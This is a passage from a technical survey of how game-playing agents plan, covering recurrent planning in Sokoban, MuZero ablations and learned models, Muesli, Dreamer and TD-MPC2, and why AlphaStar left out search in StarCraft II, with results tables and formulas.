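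The account is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. Negative values from walls also don't obviously explain the corridor that Bush and colleagues observed, because the problem there was the player's access to the box.

Recurrence isn't necessary for forming a plan. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has no memory and so has to plan afresh before every move. The DRC can carry an unfinished plan forward, correct it later and delay a push while it does so. Leela can't do any of this, so if its last layer discards a winning move, as Sandmann and colleagues observed, it has no further pass in which to recover the move.

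Even so, more internal steps only partly substitute for search. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the DRC's output stage so that it could handle larger boards, then tested it on simple zigzag corridors. The modified network solved corridors up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 on, no matter how many extra steps it had. The plan faded as it grew longer. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 extended the limit to 25×25, but the network still failed on much larger levels, and larger multipliers could make the plan unstable. A conventional search avoids this problem because it keeps an exact record of every position it reaches.

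Sokoban also suits this network unusually well. A push moves a box one square, and a DRC layer passes information from each square to its neighbours, so a route can spread across the network's grid much as a box moves across the board. The LSTM without this grid layout solved only 74% of levels. Some chess pieces can cross the board in one move, and the opponent makes every second move, so a recurrent chess network might need to plan quite differently.

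## MuZero and its relatives: what planning adds in training and in play

The DRC plans without search or a built-in model of Sokoban. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a model of the game and uses it for tree search. Researchers can switch this search off in training, in play or in both, so experiments with MuZero give unusually direct evidence of where search is worth the computation.

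### A learned model of the game

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out which moves are legal, what position follows each move and when the game has ended. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser and colleagues replace the rules with three networks:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

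The representation network h turns the agent's observations, such as a Go board or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a hidden state, a grid of numbers. The dynamics network g takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction network f gives a policy and a value for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a position. To look five moves ahead, the search applies g five times. Outside code supplies the legal moves for the current position only. Deeper in the tree, the search could follow an illegal move or continue past the end of the game, but the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

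In training, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game and feeds the actual moves to g for five steps. It then adjusts all three networks to bring the predicted rewards, values and policies closer to their targets. The model only has to predict what the search uses, so its hidden state doesn't need to resemble the board or the screen. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent.

Search affects MuZero in three places. During training it chooses the actions, which determines the positions the agent learns from. It also produces the training targets. The policy learns to match the visit counts, as in AlphaZero, and in Atari video games, which can last 30 minutes, the search supplies part of the value target too:

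$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

Here u is the reward the agent received at each step, γ is a discount of 0.997 that makes later rewards count slightly less, and ν is the search's estimate of the rewards still to come after n = 10 steps. Search also chooses the moves at test time.

### More search in Go and in Atari

MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. In Go, it slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength. Atari results are usually reported as human-normalized scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. MuZero's median over 57 games was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent.

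Extra search during play helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. When Schrittwieser and colleagues raised the thinking time in Go from 0.1 seconds, the amount used in training, to 10 seconds, MuZero kept gaining strength and matched AlphaZero, which searches with the exact rules. In Atari, the average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and declined a little. MuZero did well there even with one simulation, which amounts to playing from the policy network alone. The researchers suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training, and that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go.

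Search during training made a large difference even in Atari. In Ms. Pacman, the final score was much lower when the researchers removed the search and replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning, which learns action-values from rewards without a model. But this test changed the training targets, the network's outputs and the search all at once, so it can't show which use of search mattered. With search, the agent learned an effective policy from only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions, and more simulations gave much better results.

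### Switching off one use at a time

Jessica Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind separated these uses in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained MuZero on eight tasks:

- two Atari games, Ms. Pacman and Hero
- Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes
- Sokoban
- Go on a 9×9 board
- three physics simulations, in which the agent balances a double pendulum (Acrobot), makes a cheetah run or makes a humanoid stand.

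Full MuZero was compared with four reduced variants. "One-Step" looks only one step ahead to compute its training targets and acts from the policy. "Learn" uses a deep search to compute the targets but not to choose actions. "Data" uses a deep search to choose actions in training but looks only one step ahead to compute its targets. "Learn+Data" uses a deep search for both, so it trains exactly like full MuZero, but it acts from the policy at test time.

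The table sets an untrained agent at 0 and full MuZero at 100. The last column is the difference between full MuZero and Learn+Data.

| Task | Simulations per move | Learn | Data | Learn+Data | Added by search at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 50 | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
| 9×9 Go | 150 | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 44.5 |
| Humanoid | 50 | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Sokoban | 25 | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 11.9 |
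| Ms. Pacman | 50 | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 | 5.2 |
| Minipacman | 10 | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 | 3.2 |
| Hero | 50 | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 | −0.3 |
| Median | | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 | 9.7 |

One-Step had a median of 46.7. Most of the improvement therefore comes from search in training, and a typical agent keeps about 90% of its performance without search at test time.

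In the exceptions, removing test-time search lowers performance substantially. The Acrobot score falls from 620 to 203. In Go, the win rate against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, falls from 72% to 40%, a loss of about 235 points by the Elo formula. In Sokoban, the share of levels solved drops from 97% to 85%, so the agent fails five times as many levels, though the drop looks small on the normalized scale.

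The DRC of Guez and colleagues solved 99% of those levels without search, although on a different training schedule. Hamrick and colleagues used a DRC as the dynamics network of their Sokoban agent. When this agent plays without search, its policy acts on the output of the representation network and never runs the DRC, so switching off search also removes the part of the network best suited to planning.

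Medians also hide some weak training runs. The worst Cheetah run scored 592 without test-time search and 868 with it, and the worst Humanoid run scored 426 and 712. Search may therefore compensate for a poorly trained policy even where it adds little to a good one. However, the comparison could exaggerate the gains from search, because the searchless variants draw each action at random from the policy's probabilities instead of taking the most probable one. Full MuZero also draws at random, but from visit counts that the program sharpens as training goes on.

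Whether targets or data mattered more depended on the task. In Sokoban, the Data variant learned nothing, while search-based targets alone brought the agent to 69% of full strength. In Acrobot, where rewards are rare, the Learn variant learned nothing, but it earned rewards once its model also learned to predict observations. This suggests that the model had been too poor to link rare rewards to the actions that led to them.

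### Search depth and budget

Hamrick and colleagues next varied the search used in training and tested the resulting policies without search. Search depth made little difference in most tasks. Deeper trees helped in Sokoban, Go, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but a search only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees clearly hurt performance in Minipacman.

The number of simulations strongly affected performance in every task, and too many lowered it in several. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per move were enough to learn well. The researchers also tried using the selection rule only for the first move of each simulation and drawing all later moves from the policy. This simpler search, which needs no tree, did as well as the full one in every task except Go.

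They then varied the search that fully trained agents used at test time, in every task except Go. Full MuZero scored 7.4 points higher than the same agents without search. Raising the budget to 625 simulations helped a little in Acrobot and Sokoban, hurt in Minipacman and had no clear effect elsewhere. The median score was 4.7 points lower with 625 simulations than with the normal budget.

An inaccurate model could explain this, so the researchers let the search use the real game simulator instead of the learned model. The median gain over normal MuZero was still only about two points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. But in that game the simulator revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible, so no learned model could be expected to match it.

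Breadth-first search did far worse, even with the real simulator. It tries every action at one depth before going deeper, ignores the policy, and picks the action with the highest estimated value. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five steps of this search evaluate the result of each action once, and the agent did much worse than with its policy alone. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to the value network, which is unreliable after actions the policy would rarely choose. In chess, the same method made AlphaZero and Leela stronger than their policies, so the severity of the problem must depend on the game or the training.

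### New mazes

Researchers often argue that a model should help an agent cope with new situations, because the agent can use it to work out what to do instead of relying on habit. To test this, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 fixed mazes and then placed them in new mazes, some from the same generator and others with a different layout.

Search with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations and lowered them sharply beyond that. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new kind of maze. They also began to fall at 3,125 simulations, even though the simulator is error-free. The search still depended on policy and value networks trained on the old mazes. Hamrick and colleagues point out that if those networks do carry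 over to new mazes, the agent may not need a model for this purpose.

### Models that fail on unfamiliar behaviour

MuZero's model learns from the agent's own games, so it sees mostly the actions that the agent prefers. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well it predicts the results of other actions. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the rewards r that the real game gave with the rewards u that the model predicted:

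$$\text{error} = \left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_t^k\right|$$

The model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate a policy well, and its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the training data. This limits what planning can discover, because a much better strategy would usually involve unfamiliar actions. MuZero's search partly avoids the problem because its selection rule favours actions that are likely under the policy, for which the model is more accurate, but this also keeps the search close to what the agent already does.

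Even so, planning gave He and colleagues' agents substantially better results than the policy alone throughout training, which seems to conflict with the small gains in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks. One explanation He and colleagues offer is that the policies in those tasks were already close to optimal. They also caution that part of the benefit in their own tasks may come from the value network, which the search applies to future states, rather than from the model's accuracy.

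To inspect the model's predictions, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures of the game, for 9×9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku and three Atari games. In the board games, the pictures stayed accurate for a few predicted moves but were blurred after 20. In the Atari games, they deteriorated much sooner, especially beyond the five steps that MuZero's model is trained to predict, and small moving objects were affected most. Predictions were also worse for positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer reaches.

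Decoded images are an imperfect test of a model that doesn't have to reproduce the screen. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even when the hidden state came straight from the current frame, before the model had made any predictions. The agent still played well, so the hidden state may hold information about the ball that the decoder can't draw. Guei and colleagues conclude that search compensates for many of the model's errors, presumably because it averages over many simulations, but that very large search trees still weaken play.

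### Agents that use a model only in training

If most of the benefit of planning comes during training, an agent could use a model there and play from its policy. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, built one at DeepMind. Muesli learns a model like MuZero's but never runs a deep search, even in training. To improve its policy, it looks one step ahead and estimates the value of each action as the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Subtracting the value of the current state gives the action's advantage, and the policy then moves towards the target

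$$\pi_{\text{target}}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{prior}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\bigl(\operatorname{clip}(\text{adv}(s,a), -1, 1)\bigr)$$

where π_prior is an earlier version of the policy. Suppose two actions each have a probability of 0.5 and their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The target probabilities are then 0.73 and 0.27. Clipping limits the damage from a bad estimate, because no target can shift more than 46% of the probability, however large the advantages. A second part of the update uses the rewards that the agent actually received over several steps.

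On the 57 Atari games, Muesli reached a median score of 1,041% after training on 200 million frames. MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero that repeats its search on old games to get new training targets, scored 1,047% with a similar network and the same number of frames. Both figures have a standard error of 40 points, so the agents performed about equally well. With a smaller network, Muesli beat an agent that used tree search for both acting and learning. Limiting its search depth improved that agent's performance, which suggests the smaller model was too inaccurate for deep planning.

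The model helped Muesli even though the agent never planned more than one step ahead. When Hessel and colleagues trained the model to predict one step ahead instead of five, performance fell. Learning to predict further ahead apparently gives the network a better internal description of the game, which the policy can use.

Muesli's one-step look-ahead could replace deep search in Atari but not in Go. In 9×9 Go, Muesli won about 75% of its games against Pachi without search, close to the 72% for Hamrick and colleagues' full MuZero, but the two studies used different networks and amounts of training. In Hessel and colleagues' own comparison, an agent trained and tested with 150 simulations per move was stronger than Muesli. Giving Muesli a tree search at test time closed only part of the gap, so the rest presumably came from the other agent's use of search in training.

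### Training in imagination

Dreamer, a family of agents developed since 2019, uses its model more heavily in training. In the procedure that *TransDreamer* (2022) describes, the agent first learns a world model from real experience. It then uses the model to simulate a fixed number of steps from states in its memory, with the current policy choosing the actions. The model predicts the rewards along these imagined trajectories, a value network estimates the rewards after them, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. Because the model is a neural network, the program can also calculate how a small change in an action would alter later rewards and adjust the policy accordingly.

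Dreamer's policy learns mainly from trajectories generated by its world model. *World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this from more cautious methods that use a model only to add some artificial experience to the real data. Errors in the model can do more harm in Dreamer because its policy relies more on generated data. In play, the model still turns observations into the state that the policy reads, but the agent doesn't simulate futures before it acts.

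*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version of Dreamer mastered over 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned its world model from 2,500 hours of recorded human Minecraft play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that its policy first copied human players and then improved by practicing only inside the world model. The larger model is slower to run, but this mainly slows training.

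Better models can therefore strengthen an agent that doesn't search. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) reports that DreamingV2, which learns to predict future hidden states instead of reconstructing images, outperformed the second version of Dreamer by over 30% on simulated robot-arm tasks. Both agents act directly from their policies, so the improvement comes from what the policy learned.

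Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) designed *TD-MPC2* for continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers, such as the forces on a robot's joints, and the agent can't list every option. At every step, it uses its model to optimize a short sequence of future actions, then carries out only the first. Like MuZero's, its model doesn't reconstruct observations. With the same settings for every task, TD-MPC2 improved on earlier model-based and model-free agents across 104 tasks, and a single network with 317 million parameters learned 80 tasks. But the agents compared also differ in their models and training, so these results don't show how much planning at each step contributes.

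### When planning at decision time pays

In Hamrick and colleagues' results, the most useful predictor of how much a task gains from test-time search is whether deeper search helps during training. Across the eight tasks, the ranking by effect of search depth on the learned policy has a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking by gain from test-time search. Go, Acrobot and Sokoban are near the top of both rankings, and Hero and Minipacman are at the bottom. Eight tasks are too few for a firm rule, but the pattern makes sense because some tasks depend on exact consequences several steps ahead, and a policy can't store the right answer for every situation. A game's visual complexity and its reputation for requiring strategy are poorer guides, since Acrobot, a pendulum task, benefited more than Go did.

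Long searches need an accurate model, but an accurate model isn't enough to make planning useful. Searching with the real simulator added only about two points in the median task, because the policies already chose well in most situations. The search also needs a good policy to guide it, as the collapse of breadth-first search showed. Planning therefore helps most when the policy suggests sensible actions but still makes mistakes that a few steps of look-ahead can reveal.

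More training may reduce those mistakes, but it doesn't always remove the benefit of search. Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with and without search at many points in training. Search kept a visible advantage throughout in Ms. Pacman, even as the policy improved, and a much larger one in Go. Whether a developer should use search during play depends on how much computing time each simulation takes and how much it improves the results. Hamrick and colleagues' Hero agent could drop all 50 simulations per action with no measurable loss, but their Go agent would lose almost half its wins without search.

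## StarCraft II: AlphaStar and the reasons for leaving search out

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight until one has lost every building. Players don't take turns, and the game advances 22.4 steps per second whether or not they have decided what to do. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in 2019 without search, as *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes.

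### Why search is hard in real time

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, briefly explain that AlphaStar leaves search out because search runs into difficulties when its model of the game is imperfect. In StarCraft II the model can't be perfect, because a "fog of war" hides every enemy unit that a player's own units don't see. The game engine is an exact simulator, but it works from the full state of the game. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* that no player has access to that state. An agent using search would have to guess what the opponent has built, where the enemy army is and what it will do next.

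StarCraft also leaves little time for search. The table compares AlphaZero's 2017 chess match with AlphaStar's games, on the generous assumption that a StarCraft search could run at AlphaZero's speed of 80,000 positions a second.

| | Chess, AlphaZero | StarCraft II, AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 60 s | 0.37 s on average |
| Decisions per player in a game | Dozens | About 1,600 in ten minutes |
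| Possible actions per decision | About 30 | About 10²⁶ |
| Simulations per decision | 4.8 million | About 30,000 |
| Simulations per possible action | 160,000 | 3 × 10⁻²² |

A search can cope with so many actions by considering only a few that the policy network proposes. If it tries every combination of 20 actions per decision, 30,000 simulations reach between three and four decisions ahead, or little more than a second of play, even if the opponent does nothing. MCTS would look further along promising lines, but the benefit of investing in new technology may take minutes to appear.

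The assumed speed is also far too high for the real game engine. In training, each AlphaStar agent learned from 16,000 simultaneous games, which ran on the equivalent of about 4,200 processor cores. The training program processed 50,000 decisions a second and used each one twice, so each core produced about six new decisions a second. At that rate, one core could simulate about two decisions in the 0.37 seconds before AlphaStar's next decision. This estimate is rough because it includes time the games spent waiting for the networks. Racing and the team game Dota 2 impose similar deadlines. In all three games, the situation keeps changing while a search runs, so a long search makes the agent slower to react.

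### Searching over scripts

These obstacles are much smaller in a single battle. Both armies are mostly in view, the fight is short, and researchers can write a fast simulator for it. *Asymmetric Action Abstractions for Multi-Unit Control in Adversarial Real-Time Games* (2017) reports that search scaled to large battles more easily than the learning methods of the time, probably because of such simulators. But standard search over individual actions worked well only with a few units.

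To handle more units, researchers search over scripts. A script, as *Portfolio Search and Optimization for General Strategy Game-Playing* (2021) defines it, gives a unit an action in any situation. It might tell the unit to attack the closest enemy, attack the weakest one or run away. The search only has to decide which script each unit should follow. One such method is Portfolio Greedy Search, which *Online Reinforcement Learning-Based Dynamic Adaptive Evaluation Function for Real-Time Strategy Tasks* (2025) describes in roughly these steps:

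1. Simulate the battle with each script, and use the results to give every unit a starting script.
2. Take one unit at a time, try every script for it in simulated battles, and keep the best.
3. Improve the opponent's choices in the same way, then return to the player's own, for a fixed number of rounds.

Eight units and six scripts give about 1.7 million combinations, but one pass through step 2 needs only 48 simulated battles. However, the search can't find a tactic that no combination of scripts produces. Researchers still use scripts for StarCraft combat. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026) uses several, including one that sacrifices a few units to lure the enemy.

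Search can also handle a whole game if the game is small enough. MicroRTS is a simple strategy game designed for research. *Combining Strategic Learning and Tactical Search in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2017) describes a MicroRTS program that divides its computing time between strategy and combat, and gives all of it to strategy when no units are fighting. The search over strategies is manageable because there are only four options.

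A network without search can also do well in microRTS. The agent in *Gym-μRTS* (2021) outperformed every other bot in its test pool on one 16×16 map. It had the most trouble with Droplet, a bot that combines scripts with MCTS and usually destroyed the network's first barracks. The network then kept trying to build another until it ran out of resources. When the first barracks survived, the network usually won. It had little practice at responding to such early attacks because few other bots made them. According to *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), the trained network RAISocketAI won the 2023 microRTS competition, and a hand-written, rule-based program came second on the publicly known maps.

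Many bots for the full game of the original StarCraft combined hand-written rules with search. Vinyals and colleagues write that none had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player, even though the most successful ones could see the whole map at once or perform tens of thousands of actions a minute.

### What AlphaStar sees and does

Learning agents also started out weak. *StarCraft II* (2017) introduced the game as a research challenge, and its baseline agents couldn't beat even the easiest built-in opponent in a full game.

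AlphaStar receives a coarse map of the whole battlefield and a list of visible units and their attributes. Like a human player, it has a camera that shows part of the map in detail and must be moved to inspect other parts. For enemy units outside the camera's view, it receives only their owner, type and position.

Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where they should do it and when AlphaStar will next observe the game. The network chooses these parts in sequence, so each choice can depend on the earlier ones. An LSTM gives the network a memory, because a scout may see something that becomes important minutes later. Only the policy network runs during play. A value network assists in training, where it also receives the opponent's observations. When the researchers withheld those observations in a test, the agent's average win rate fell from 82% to 22%.

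AlphaStar observes the game every 370 milliseconds on average, though it can choose to wait several seconds. Its action takes effect about 110 milliseconds after each observation. If an attack begins just after an observation, AlphaStar typically needs nearly half a second to respond. A separate program limits it to 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates.

### Imitating human players

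Training began with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the ranking. The network learned to predict each player's next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. Vinyals and colleagues then trained it further on 16,000 games that highly rated players had won. This raised its win rate against the "elite" built-in bot from 87% to 96% in Protoss mirror matches. (Protoss, Terran and Zerg are the game's three races, each with its own units and buildings.)

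The network could also receive a summary of a human player's strategy, called z. It contains the first 20 units and buildings in order and a record of what the player produced during the game. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the main reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Some training games also rewarded the agent for following a z drawn from human games. Training penalized the agent whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network.

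Vinyals and colleagues use air units to explain why this was necessary. An agent that has learned to fight on the ground will play worse if it switches to air units it can't yet use well. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of actions needed to build an air force and fight with it. A reward for following a human air strategy gives the agent a reason to keep practising until the strategy works. When AlphaStar played against humans online, it received no z and chose its own strategy.

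### The league

In StarCraft, strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. An agent that trains only against its latest version can go round in such a circle, forgetting how to beat opponents it used to defeat. DeepMind therefore kept frozen copies of earlier agents in a league. A learning agent A meets a frozen opponent B with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f\bigl(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B]\bigr)}{\sum_{C} f\bigl(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C]\bigr)}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

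where C runs over the possible opponents and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. Suppose A beats three opponents with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and p is 2. It then plays them in 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. An opponent that A always beats drops out entirely.

The league had three kinds of learning agent:

- **Main agents**, one for each race, were the agents that DeepMind later tested against humans. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players chosen by the formula. The remaining 15% were against players they had forgotten how to beat and past main exploiters.
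- **Main exploiters**, one for each race, looked for weaknesses in the main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in over 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league stored a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network.
- **League exploiters**, two for each race, looked for strategies that would beat every player in the league.

A main exploiter plays much the same role as the adversaries that beat KataGo, but its opponents kept training and could learn from their defeats. Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips, and the league grew to almost 900 players. The researchers found about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

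### Results against human players

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, which has its own rating scale similar to Elo. The last column applies AlphaStar's percentile to the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

| Race | Rating after imitation only | Final rating | Games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg | Human players rated higher |
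|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 | About 60 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 | About 130 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 | About 220 |

All three agents reached Grandmaster, the highest league, but they were not superhuman. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who worked with DeepMind, had a rating of about 6,334. Battle.net's rating model estimates the chance of winning as

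$$\Pr[1 \text{ beats } 2] \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{568}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives a player with TLO's rating a 54% chance against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent.

AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents couldn't prepare for it. Blizzard, the game's publisher, had changed the set of maps shortly before the test. AlphaStar had trained on four of the seven current maps, and DeepMind used only those four.

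### What human data and the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each training method contributed in a smaller experiment, with only Protoss mirror matches on one map and much less training. Each row from the third to the last adds one method to the row above it.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
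| Plus the penalty for moving away from the imitation network | 1,400 |
| Plus human strategies (z) | 1,540 |
| Plus main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Plus league exploiters | 1,824 |

On the same scale, the built-in "very easy" bot rated 418 and the elite bot 603, so the agent trained without human data was weaker than a bot for beginners. The gap is large, though more training might have helped. Human data was also needed throughout training. When reinforcement learning started from the imitation network but made no further use of human data, it added only 84 points.

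The two kinds of exploiter together added 284 points. But a single rating can fail to show the benefit of varied opponents. An agent trained by self-play alone was rated 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 for an agent that also played past versions. Yet its average win rate against the past version it did worst against was only 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

### Disputes over speed and camera

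AlphaStar first played professionals in December 2018, in matches that DeepMind presented in January 2019. It beat TLO and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each, though TLO wasn't playing his usual race. This early version had no camera restriction, faced looser limits on its actions, and played only one race on one map. A prototype with the camera restriction then lost to MaNa. *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, describes the later conditions as "professionally approved".

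The approval came from TLO, who co-wrote the paper, so his judgement isn't independent. He found AlphaStar's control excellent and precise, but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. He also noticed that it sometimes missed something when he did several things at once.

AlphaStar still has some advantages over human players. It can select any group of its units across the map, target places outside the camera view more accurately, and directly read some facts that people have to infer or remember, such as an enemy's armour upgrades. But the camera was a handicap, lowering imitation agents' win rate against the elite bot from 96% to 87% in a test.

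Action counts only partly show whether AlphaStar's speed was fair. As Terran, it averaged 183 effective actions per minute, slightly more than the 174 for humans, but its maximum was lower, at 571 compared with 873. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are hard to compare because a computer can carry out a different action precisely at every step. Speed alone doesn't explain AlphaStar's strength. In the smaller experiment, agents trained with half the normal action limit were rated only four points lower than those trained with the normal limit. Agents trained with no limit were rated 148 points lower, possibly because they spent more effort refining their control of units than learning varied strategies.

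AlphaStar's ability to adapt is less certain. Its memory let it respond to events within a game, but its parameters stayed fixed during the anonymous ladder test and it carried nothing over to the next game, so an opponent who found a weakness could presumably exploit it repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues note that the test didn't directly measure this risk.

### What search could have added

A later DeepMind study, *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), did add search to a StarCraft II agent. The study trained agents only on recorded human games. One was a version of MuZero, which searches with a learned model and so needed no copy of the game engine. At each step, the search evaluated 20 actions sampled from the policy. It selected only the type of action and the delay before the agent next observed the game, while the imitation policy selected the units and targets.

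| Agent | Search in play | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | No | 1380 |
| MuZero, trained on human games | No | 1425 |
| The same MuZero | MCTS | 1578 |
| Best agent improved by reinforcement learning on the recorded games | No | 1563 |
| AlphaStar, final version | No | 2968 |

Search added 153 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.71 against the same agent without it. Real-time play therefore doesn't make search useless, although Mathieu and colleagues note that it slowed the agent's decisions. But reinforcement learning on the same recorded games produced a searchless agent only 15 points weaker. AlphaStar's final version was almost 1,400 points ahead, after training with several orders of magnitude more computing power. (Its exact rating means little, because it won practically every game against these opponents.)

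Using the search results as training targets, as MuZero normally does, made the agent worse. The policy soon collapsed to a few actions whose values the network overestimated. Mathieu and colleagues think the search was choosing actions unlike those in the human games, and that the network's value estimates for those unfamiliar actions were unreliable. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021), the same approach worked best on recorded Atari games, which have at most 18 actions per step.

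Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments help show which mistakes look-ahead can correct. In their agent, a language model proposes an action, and a second model, StarWM, predicts what the player will see five seconds later. The language model then keeps or revises its proposal. This is a minimal form of search, since it examines only one continuation. In one example, the agent planned to build a supply depot, which raises the limit on army size. StarWM predicted that the depot would use up most of the player's minerals while plenty of supply remained unused, and the agent trained a worker instead.

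With the larger of two language models, look-ahead raised wins from 13 to 28 in 60 games against three levels of built-in opponent. Part of such a gain may come from the chance to revise a decision. In a separate test with the smaller model, revision without prediction reduced the supply block rate (how often a lack of supply held up production) from 59% to 9%. Adding StarWM's predictions reduced it further to 6% and raised wins from one to four in 20 games.

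StarWM predicted the player's own side well but not the enemy's. Its error for the positions of the player's own units and buildings was 3.5, compared with 8.4 for assuming nothing would change. Its error for the enemy was 18.1, worse than the 16.1 for assuming no change. Giving the model earlier observations helped only slightly.

Search might have corrected some of AlphaStar's short-term mistakes, such as spending resources poorly or taking an unfavourable fight against visible units. It would have helped less against a hidden army or with a strategy whose benefits appear minutes later. It couldn't have replaced training against the league's varied opponents, because a search that relies on the agent's own value estimates inherits the errors in those estimates, as KataGo's did.

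Even the short-term gains may not carry over to a strong agent. Look-ahead increased the smaller language model's decision time from about 2 seconds to 12, and Zhang and colleagues paused the game during the look-ahead. StarCraft II normally advances about 270 steps in 12 seconds. The built-in opponents were also at levels 5 to 7, while both agents in *TStarBots* (2018) had beaten levels 1 to 10, the last three of which cheat. An agent that makes so many simple mistakes has much more to gain from look-ahead than a Grandmaster.

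### Later agents and internal plans

League training also worked outside DeepMind. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a Zerg agent that used it and played against Grandmaster and Master players. Its developers couldn't access Battle.net's rating system, so a direct comparison with AlphaStar isn't possible. Agents trained with far less computing power are much weaker. The single-network agents in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) took several days to train and could compete with only some of the built-in bots.

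It is unclear whether AlphaStar plans internally. Vinyals and colleagues measured its win rates and the units it built, which don't show whether the network represents future actions. Its LSTM could carry a plan from one decision to the next, as the DRC does in Sokoban. But Mathieu and colleagues found that imitation agents without memory beat a built-in bot in 84% of games, while those with an LSTM won 70%. Memory may be less necessary for following a plan in StarCraft because the player's existing buildings reveal much of the plan.

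The methods from the Sokoban studies would suit this question. Researchers could train a probe to predict the agent's next few buildings from its internal state, then check whether the probe does better than one that sees only the current observations. If it does, they could alter the part of the state the probe relies on and see whether the agent builds something else. They should run this test without z, because an agent that receives a human build order as input already has a plan from outside.

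## Dota 2: OpenAI Five

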